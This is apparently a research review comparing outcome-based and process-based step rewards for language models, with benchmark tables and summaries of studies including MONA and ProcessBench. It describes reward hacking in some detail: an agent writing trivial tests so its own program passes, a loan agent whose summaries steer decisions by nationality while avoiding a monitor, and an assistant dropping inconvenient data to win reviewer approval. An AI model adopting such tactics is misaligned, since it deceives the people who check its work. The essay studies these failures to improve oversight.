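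How much a student can correct depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) derives bounds for the case where the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Random mistakes fit this case because no simple rule predicts them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared random label noise with mistakes that the strong model could easily imitate, and found that the type of mistake mattered a great deal, as well as the number. It also warns that future models may be very good at imitating human supervisors, including their mistakes.

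A reviewer who consistently accepts reports with dropped data is making a mistake that a scoring model can easily learn to imitate. If the reviewer accepts 90% of these reports, scoring dropped data at 0.9 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.33 per example, while scoring it at 0.3 gives 1.12. With enough verdicts, training will push the score towards 0.9. With few verdicts, the score might stay low, but it would then be useful because it predicted the reviewer badly. A developer who tests the model on how well it predicts verdicts would treat this as a defect and try to fix it.

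Any oversight gained in this way comes from what the model learned in pretraining. It also has little to do with scoring steps, since an outcome reward model (ORM) starts with the same knowledge. A developer can use that knowledge by asking a language model to grade the steps, without training it to agree with the reviewer.

### Lucky guesses

The solution that reached 14 through two sign errors looks like a counterexample, because rollouts give its first faulty line a low score even though its final answer matches the answer key.

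The low score comes from the judge's verdicts on other continuations of the same line. With eight rollouts, the developer has asked the answer key eight more questions. Training on final verdicts alone does the same kind of averaging across many attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out when this favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, the average credit from GRPO with large groups is

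sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

So training favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. For instance, with p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound reasoning gets +0.61 and unsound reasoning gets −0.61. But the same formulas describe the research assistant, if keeping the data counts as sound. There α is 0.5 and β is 0.9, so keeping the data gets −0.44 and dropping it gets +0.44. Averaging discourages faults that usually lead to rejection but reinforces those that usually lead to acceptance.

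In mathematics, Wen and colleagues found evidence that α is usually greater than β. They used another AI model to check the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The trained model solved more problems than the original for every K they tried, up to 1,024.

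The assumption is less safe elsewhere. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems, with a reward for the answer and a smaller reward for the format. The share of correct answers on a hard test set rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the reasoning still often contained invalid steps.

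Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. After outcome-only training of a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, this dependence had fallen on 19 of them. On 18, it was so low that the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Rollouts would help little there, because they would succeed about as often after a bad line as after a good one.

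### Work that no judge has examined

A learned score can be applied to any problem, including those without an answer key, which is why Setlur and colleagues use an ORM when the correct answer is unknown. A step score can also warn of failure before a task is finished. For example, a coding agent might be about to delete a database that its program needs. A low score at that point could prevent the damage, whereas the test suite would fail the program an hour after the deletion.

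Compared with having no supervision, a step reward learned from final outcomes gives the developer an estimate of many verdicts that the judge never gave. This is an important benefit for safety, but it extends the same judge's standard to new cases. The estimate contains no new information about what the designer wants, and it may be unreliable on work unlike the training data. If the test suite would have rejected an agent's work anyway, an early warning from the step reward does not meet the definition of added oversight. If reviewers approved of a research assistant dropping data, the reward will still score that highly in a field where no reviewer is available, at least if it generalises as intended.

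### A better-behaved prover

Premise 2 fails if the developer credits each step only with its own advantage under a different prover, which can correct the judge's mistake. Suppose the assistant's prover is a policy that always reports which measurements it left out. The reviewer accepts 20% of the prover's reports when data has been dropped and 60% when none has. Dropping data still raises the assistant's own expected verdict by 0.4, but it lowers the prover's by 0.4. If the effective reward gives the prover's advantage a weight α above 1, training favours keeping the data.

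The same reviewer gives all the verdicts in this invented example. The correction works because the prover is honest about what it did, which lets the reviewer see the problem. The developer must therefore already have an honest policy and know that it is honest. That knowledge comes from elsewhere and reaches the assistant through the step scores.

The usual advice for choosing a prover would exclude this one because its advantages conflict with the policy's. A deceptive prover would look better if its chance of acceptance rose sharply after dropping data. Choosing provers by how quickly they improve the verdict therefore tends to select those that share the judge's blind spots.

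In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small example of useful step rewards. An agent on a grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run once it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers rewarded the agent's moves using the value function of a policy that did not block the camera. When they trained each move only on its own immediate reward, the agent did not learn to block the camera. The designers had supplied the missing knowledge of what they wanted by choosing a policy that behaved that way.

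Myopic optimisation is not enough without such a policy. Under the research assistant's own value function, dropping data has an immediate advantage of +0.2 because that function already accounts for the reviewer's later verdict. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each step with the results of rollouts from a frozen model, and the reward hacking returned even though the training was myopic.

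### Stopping before the optimum

Real training stops long before the optimum, so two rewards with the same ranking can produce very different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write. The minimum training time grows as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times longer. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward sometimes gave better results than the true reward when it separated the responses more clearly.

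Proper shaping does not change this variance, because it shifts the total reward for every response to a prompt by the same amount. If it speeds up training in other ways, the research assistant will have learned more of the fault by the time the developer stops training.

Step scores could sometimes improve the result by changing the order in which a policy learns things. Suppose the assistant could also learn to design better experiments, after which the reviewer would accept 95% of its honest reports. Without step scores, it might first discover the trick of dropping data and then stop exploring. Step scores might help it learn good design early enough that it never gains from dropping data, but they could equally help it find the trick first. They contain no new information about intentions, and the developer can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether the assistant has learned good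 design or the trick.

### Finding the step to read

A software agent's run may contain hundreds of actions, far more than a person wants to read, but step scores can show where something changed. If the policy opens a file that contains the answer, its expected verdict may jump from 0.3 to nearly 1 in a single step. A person who looks at that step will see the cheating. Step scores used this way can lead to added oversight, because a person then judges behaviour that the final check would have accepted.

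The new information comes from the person, since a legitimate breakthrough and a stolen answer can look the same to the scoring model. The developer also has to choose the right steps to read. People searching for mistakes tend to read the lowest-scoring steps, but a step that deceives the judge raises the expected verdict. In the research example, a reviewer of low-scoring steps would find the assistant's decisions to keep awkward data. It is better to review large unexplained increases, though this will miss a deception that the policy builds up over many small steps.

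The text at the chosen step must also be clear enough to judge. Yu and colleagues asked another model to work out the answer from the written reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. If the two answers differ, the reasoning is incomplete on its own. The rate of agreement between the two answers fell on 17 of the 40 tasks during outcome-only training. Some of the reasoning had turned into vague plans with no calculations to check.

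If the developer then trains on the person's judgments, the resulting step rewards are no longer purely outcome-distilled. They also contain information from someone who read the process, as in the original proposals for process supervision.

### A reward that can correct can also be exploited

These objections imply that step rewards can correct the judge's mistakes only if they can change which policies are best, but then they may also add new mistakes for the policy to exploit. If they cannot change which policies are best, a policy cannot profit from exploiting them in the long run.

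A reward that differs from the judge's verdict will almost always reverse some of the judge's preferences, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. They prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards can avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same average. Considering only policies close to the best does not avoid the problem.

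An example illustrates part of the proof. Suppose two rewards agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A developer can mix these two policies, for example by using the best one in 70% of runs and the worst one in the rest. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 60% mix under the first reward and as good as an 80% mix under the second. The 70% mix is then better than the third policy under the first reward but worse under the second. The two rewards avoid all such reversals only if each policy is as good as the same mix under both, which means they rank all policies the same way.

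Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans the same rooms, this simplified reward never reverses the owner's preferences, but it can if the robot chooses at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and earns a reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom on 60% of days, and otherwise does nothing, is worth 1.2 on average and earns 1.2. The second robot earns more reward, although the owner prefers the first. Language models also choose their steps at random, so the stricter result applies to them.

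The first half of the dilemma guarantees only that a policy cannot gain in the long run by exploiting properly shaped step rewards. The policy can still exploit the judge, and the step rewards will help it learn how, as they do for the research assistant. The guarantee also applies only to the final ranking of policies. With limited training, harmless step rewards can still lead a policy into bad behavior that it never unlearns.

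For the second half, the source of the labels matters more than the number of rewards. Lightman and colleagues trained a large PRM on human step labels, then used it to label data for other reward models. In one version, it gave only one verdict on each finished solution. Reward models trained on these verdicts, which carried information from the human graders, still picked out correct solutions noticeably better than those trained on verdicts from an answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the large PRM could detect. Labels for every step worked better still.

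The theorem does not establish how often a reward that differs from the judge will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a single reversal between two policies is enough to meet it, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. They suggest that future work could ignore small differences or count only the reversals that training is likely to encounter. A step reward might correct many common faults and be exploitable only in rare cases, which would make it well worth using, or it could be exploitable in ways that a policy finds within a few hundred updates. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine where the step scores differ from the judge's verdicts and what a policy does when trained on those scores.

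## Whether these scores notice faulty reasoning

One direct test of whether step scores add oversight uses solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. If the faulty step gets a low score, the scoring has caught an error that an answer key would miss. Researchers have mostly run this test in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which steps are wrong. The results depend heavily on how hard the problems are and where the step labels came from.

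### The best evidence for outcome labels

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers could detect bad reasoning, and their study is still the best evidence that this is possible. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and the reasoning error, which is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. They estimated the reasoning error by having people check 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

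In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers calculated that he uses 6 a day and then wrote that there are "2 days in a day". It multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but its explanation would confuse a student.

Some policies learned by imitating human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision. Others were given only five worked examples and then trained on their own solutions, filtered to those that reached the right answer or that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and the team picked one by majority vote or with a reward model.

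| How the policy learned | How the team picked a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM with human labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
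| Own solutions that the ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The policy trained on final answers and the policy that imitated people get almost the same number of answers right, but the first has a much higher reasoning error rate, 19.8% compared with 11.4%. Picking solutions with an ORM instead of a majority vote cuts these rates to 12.4% and 4.4%. The 4.4% rate is close to the result with human step labels.

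This result is more convincing because of how the team picked solutions. Both methods first select an answer and then choose one of the solutions that reach it. Majority voting chooses at random, while the other method takes the solution with the highest ORM score. Grading against an answer key would give all of those solutions the same score, so the ORM was apparently responding to something in the steps. However, the two methods sometimes select different answers, so the way they choose among solutions may not explain the whole difference.

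The ORM's predictions also agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of that gap could arise simply because a correct first step in a solution that later fails has a good human label and a bad final-answer label, and no model can reliably predict the later mistake. But the team found a similar pattern when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself. Its errors in predicting the final-answer labels happened to bring its predictions closer to the human labels.

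If that explanation is right, the benefit depends on the ORM's limited ability. A reward model that could solve the problems would rely less on the steps, because comparing its own answer with the solution's final answer would predict the label better.

The reasoning error rates are also noisy, because the human raters often disagreed. For the last policy in the table, the rate is 2.6% if an error counts only when both raters saw it and 8.4% if one rater is enough. For the policy trained directly on right answers and paired with an ORM, the two rates are 2.1% and 22.8%. The team also had so few human labels that they started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the near-tie between the two models is not a clean comparison of outcome labels with human ones.

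### When wrong reasoning reaches the right answer

Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might not carry over to other subjects. In grade-school arithmetic, a mistake nearly always makes the final answer wrong, so "the answer is wrong" and "a step is wrong" are almost the same label.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that solutions with right answers contained errors more often when the problems were harder. The team collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, half with right answers, to problems from GSM8K, the competition collection MATH, and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. The team kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8%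 for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

The same data show how often a reward model trained on an answer key would see faulty work labeled as bad. Of the 207 faulty GSM8K solutions, 200 had wrong answers, so the key would label 97% of them as bad. Of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 500 had wrong answers, so the key would label only 66% as bad. These percentages depend on the equal split between right and wrong answers, but the difference between the two collections is large.

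In both collections, faulty solutions are more likely to fail than sound ones, so outcome labels roughly indicate whether the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues expected the labels to be less reliable in fields where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on MATH, with far more human labels than Uesato and colleagues had. Their human-labelled PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of test problems, and their ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so their results favour human labels for finding right answers but do not show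 how often either reward model rejected a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench measures error detection directly. For each solution, a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model cannot get a high F1 by approving everything. One PRM recognised 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of the two accuracies is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

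Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare label sources, fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four sets of labels. The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which each PRM picked one of eight solutions and the team checked only the answers. Scores in that column are averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
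|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (the team's own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human graders | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were the best of the four on GSM8K, which fits the 2022 results, but they did much worse than the others on the olympiad problems. The fairest comparison is between the team's own rollouts and the AI judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels gave the best results on the two harder collections, even though they came from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, which has different solutions and only MATH problems.

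On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts located 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 22.3% and 95.4% for the PRM trained on AI-judge labels. One would expect value estimates to reject sound work on hard problems, where the policy often fails.

Most of the faulty solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, so an answer key is enough to reject them. The other 521 matter for added oversight because their answers are correct despite the faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report detection rates on these solutions for each collection, which give the following totals.

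| Reward model | Source of labels | Faulty steps located, out of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 19 (4%) |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Rollouts | 73 (14%) |
| EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM | Final answers | 110 (21%) |
| Qwen model trained on human labels | Human graders | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and AI judge | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and AI judge | 342 (66%) |

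Even 21% overstates the implicit PRM's ability to find faulty steps. It accepted only about a fifth of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and a quarter of the sound Omni-MATH ones, and a model that raises so many false alarms will sometimes flag the right step by luck.

The models in the first and fourth rows were trained from the same language model. The one trained on human labels located about nine times as many of these errors as the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, so the starting model could learn to find many of them. This large gap is on the cases where the answer key is misleading, though label source may not explain all of it, because the two datasets differ in other ways and Math-Shepherd's labels came from older and weaker models.

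The two best PRMs were trained on labels on which rollouts and an AI judge agreed. The smaller one had an average F1 of 73.5 across ProcessBench. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model, scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. Requiring agreement with rollouts may help remove some of the judge's mistakes. But the judge evaluated each step, so these PRMs are not outcome-distilled.

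A developer can also skip the reward model and ask a strong language model to look for errors. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9, and its small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, well above every PRM in either paper. Current models are much better at mathematics, so they would probably score higher.

### A test that hides the problem

The ranking in the last column of the label-source table is almost the reverse of the F1 ranking. The team's own rollout labels led to the most correct answers, and human labels led to fewer. The differences are small, and majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%, so the exact order should not carry much weight. But the results do show that a PRM that is poor at finding errors can score as well on this test as one that is better at it.

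Best-of-N tests, in which a reward model picks one of N solutions, can penalise careful checking. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer despite an obvious mistake, and another reaches a wrong answer because of a subtle one. A PRM that detects only the obvious mistake will pick the second solution and be marked wrong, while a PRM that ignores the steps and predicts which answer is right may pick the first and be marked correct.

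Zhang and colleagues found signs that several PRMs had come to work much like ORMs. Developers often judge a whole solution by its lowest step score, or by the product of its step scores, which the lowest one can dominate. For four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so in these cases the solution's score depended heavily on the answer. Developers who keep whichever version does best on best-of-N tests will tend to select for this behavior.

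Lightman and colleagues' PRM, trained on human labels, had done very well on the same kind of test. It chose among solutions from the same model that had written its training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues applied those labels to solutions from Qwen models, which may have put the labels at a disadvantage. Either way, a best-of-N score is weak evidence of how well a PRM detects errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting best-of-N and error-detection results separately because they measure different properties.

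### What the scores respond to

If a reward model doesn't compare the answer with one it has worked out, it must rely on something else in the text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by altering the models' input. The scores changed little when they deleted the problem and left only the solution, but changed more when they swapped in a different problem or replaced the problem's numbers with random ones.

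They then repeated the best-of-N test with altered inputs. A small Llama model averaged 24.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with a single attempt. Picking from eight attempts gave these results:

| What the reward model saw | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Most of the benefit remained when the reward models weren't shown the problem, but vanished when they were shown the wrong one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether the parts of a text fit together and don't really understand how the solution follows from the problem.

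The data don't quite support that conclusion. A solution usually repeats the numbers it needs from the problem, and a careful reader can see that 2(3x − 7) is not 6x − 7 without knowing where the expression came from. Scores could therefore stay high when the problem is missing even if the models really are checking the algebra. The experiments also removed or replaced whole parts of the input, so they show what the scores depend on but not how many errors the models would find.

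Even so, checking for consistency provides only limited oversight. The policy that copied 14 from a file and wrote algebra around it produced a consistent solution. Such a reward model could detect an honest student's sign error and still give the copied answer a high score.

### Better use of final answers

Two research teams have recently found ways to make reward models trained on final answers better at detecting errors. Both changed how the model connects its step scores to the verdict.

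Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their model gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error, then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

The formula gives the most weight to the prefixes with the highest error probabilities, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. For example, if three prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.37, but the formula gives 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Training then compares this prediction with the final-answer label, so a wrong answer mostly raises the error probabilities of prefixes that already had high ones.

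Taking the highest pₜ, the more obvious choice, failed. The reward model learned to make a useful prediction only at the end of the solution and gave a trivial score to everything before it. Final-answer labels alone do not force a model to locate the mistake, because the complete solution is enough to predict the label.

With the weighted version, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's labels gave 27.8 with the same starting model, and an implicit PRM gave 32.5. The weighted version improves on both but is still well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The method also assumes that every step is right if the answer is right. This is false for solutions that reach a right answer through a faulty step, which are the ones that test whether the scores add oversight. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption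 is a source of noise.

In another experiment, they took human-labelled solutions, discarded the location of each error, and kept only a label for whether the solution contained any error. A smaller model trained on these labels found errors almost as well as one trained on all the human step labels. Each solution had only one label, but it came from someone who had read the steps. The models and data differ from those in the main experiment, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that checking only the final answer is a bigger weakness of answer keys than giving only one verdict per solution.

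Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for mistakes that a policy later repairs. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and r, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If v is the probability that the reasoning is sound, then

vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

If the reasoning before a step is sound with probability 0.9, and the step has b = 0.8 and r = 0.1, then v after the step is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. Training can fit v to human labels at individual steps, to the final verdict at the last step, or to both. Each v depends on the one before, so training on a wrong final answer also changes the estimates for earlier steps.

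The team compared these options with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method and labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary value model, final verdicts | 37.6 |
| New method, final verdicts | 56.2 |
| New method, human step labels | 58.3 |
| New method, both | 65.8 |

Training on final verdicts alone came within about two points of training on human labels, which is the strongest recent result in favour of outcome supervision. However, the human labels were only a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' dataset. The final verdicts also relied on more than an answer key, because a large reward model had first ranked the solutions and the dataset kept those it was confident about, partly to remove right answers with faulty reasoning. This filtering cannot explain the whole gain, because the ordinary value model learned from the same kind of verdicts and reached only 37.6. But it had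 already reduced the kind of labelling error that matters most here.

An average F1 is also only indirect evidence of added oversight. About three quarters of the faulty solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, so a method can improve its score a great deal by locating errors in solutions that the answer key already rejects. Locating those errors is valuable for credit assignment, but it doesn't establish that the method finds errors equally well in solutions the answer key accepts.

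Some of the ability to find errors may come from the underlying language model rather than from the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a PRM trained on a language model's own judgments of where solutions go wrong, without step labels or final answers. The paper reports that this training transfers the ability from the language model to a dedicated PRM.

### Beyond answer keys

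Tests of error detection exist for other subjects. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists one for logical reasoning and another, MR-Ben, that also covers physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. Both involve finding the first error in a piece of reasoning, so they need people who can identify faulty steps.

Mathematical proofs have no short final answer to check against an answer key. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose. No human has to label the steps, but a program has checked their logic, so the labels, like human ones, can mark a bad argument as wrong even when its conclusion is true.

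Agents that use tools are harder to supervise this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action is often not clearly right or wrong, and that PRMs for agents have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes. This removes the independent standard that made ProcessBench possible.

Researchers have begun to label errors in agents' runs too. *GPRM* (November 2026) tests a PRM on Agent Error Bench, a benchmark for finding the earliest critical error in runs of simulated household chores, online shopping and general assistant work. The most informative runs for judging added oversight would be those that passed the final check but that a person reading them would object to, such as one where an agent completes a purchase correctly after opening a file it had no permission to read.

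## Approval given in advance and scores taken from consequences

An agent can misbehave through several steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the tests are very easy, the program can get a perfect score even if it does not work. A reviewer who checks the tests for a faulty line, as the mathematics benchmarks require, might not find one.

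Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as a policy following a strategy that earns a high total reward but that the designer would reject, where at least two steps are each necessary for that reward but not enough on their own. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot gets a good rating by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A step can be long, because it ends only when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment.

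The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) partly attributes reward hacking by agents to sparse supervision, since a score for the final state leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. Adding rewards for those steps can still allow reward hacking if training adds up all the rewards in a run, because the policy can learn steps that look good to the person grading them and also set up a high reward later.

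### Training without credit for the future

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step a, after prefix s, that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term and favours the step that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgment, made before seeing the consequences, of how useful the step will be. Each step is trained only on its immediate reward, but the overseer can consider long-term effects when judging it. For example, an agent can earn approval for writing careful tests because the overseer expects them to help later. If the tests then raise the program's score, the test-writing step gets none of that extra reward. In practice, the developer splits each run into single steps and trains on each one as if it were a complete task.

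Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about how MONA affects the agent's incentives. They draw a graph with arrows from each choice to the things it affects. Training creates an incentive to control something if a path leads from the agent's current choice, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they stop at the step's immediate result, its reward and its approval. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by setting up a later reward, though it can still gain by making the current step look better than it is.

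The proof assumes that approval does not depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out, the graph has a path from the agent's choice through those later states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control them. Approval therefore must not depend on observed consequences, which excludes labels from rollouts, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, the paper's example. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues also rule out "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes".

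The overseer can still consult a language model, spend weeks researching what might happen or ask the agent to explain its plan. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, would also let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that loads after a click. Shah thinks this is safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

### An agent that writes its own tests

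The team's coding experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 short Python problems. For each problem, the agent first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length.

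The researchers gave the same rewards to an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and an agent trained with MONA. The only difference was whether the program's reward also counted towards the test-writing step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and that the program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA gives that step only the 0.1 earned by the tests themselves, whichever kind the agent writes.

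After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times and then an incorrect program that passed it. For a list-sorting problem, its tests used a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had kept out of training. Both kinds of agent tried the trivial tests during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agents never discovered them.

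The approval in this experiment contained no information about coverage, so it could not have taught the model to write thorough tests. At the start of training, the model's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and MONA gave it no incentive to replace them with trivial ones. This benefit depends on the model writing usable tests to begin with. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

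Ordinary training does not always produce such strategies. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each one. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on ordinary bidding, which MONA agents also used. The researchers left this experiment out of their main results because there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

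### A frozen model finishes the loan task

The clearest evidence about step scores taken from consequences comes from an artificial loan-approval task. The agent read an application and summarised it, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The designers did not want it to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. But they built the data so that nationality always predicted which decision would be rewarded, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent received 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

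With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so its decisions did depend on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The monitor's penalty seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and got similar results. They suspect that the language model avoided the subject even before this training.

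The team then kept the myopic training but changed the source of the approval. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval, instead of having a model judge the summary. *Math-Shepherd* labels the steps of mathematical solutions in essentially the same way.

The reward hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but led the frozen model to base its decisions on it.

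If μ is the frozen model, the average approval for a summary is Q^μ(s, a), the expected reward when μ makes the decision after reading it. An agent that always picks the summary with the highest Q^μ will do at least as well as μ would have done alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove this general result, known as policy improvement, and present it as an advantage of MONA over imitating an expert. Here, however, performance is measured by the outcome judge. Suppose a neutral summary leads the frozen model to match the label 70% of the time, and a summary influenced by nationality raises this to 90%. The average approval rises from 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent can learn the second kind of summary without any credit for later steps, because the approval already includes their result.

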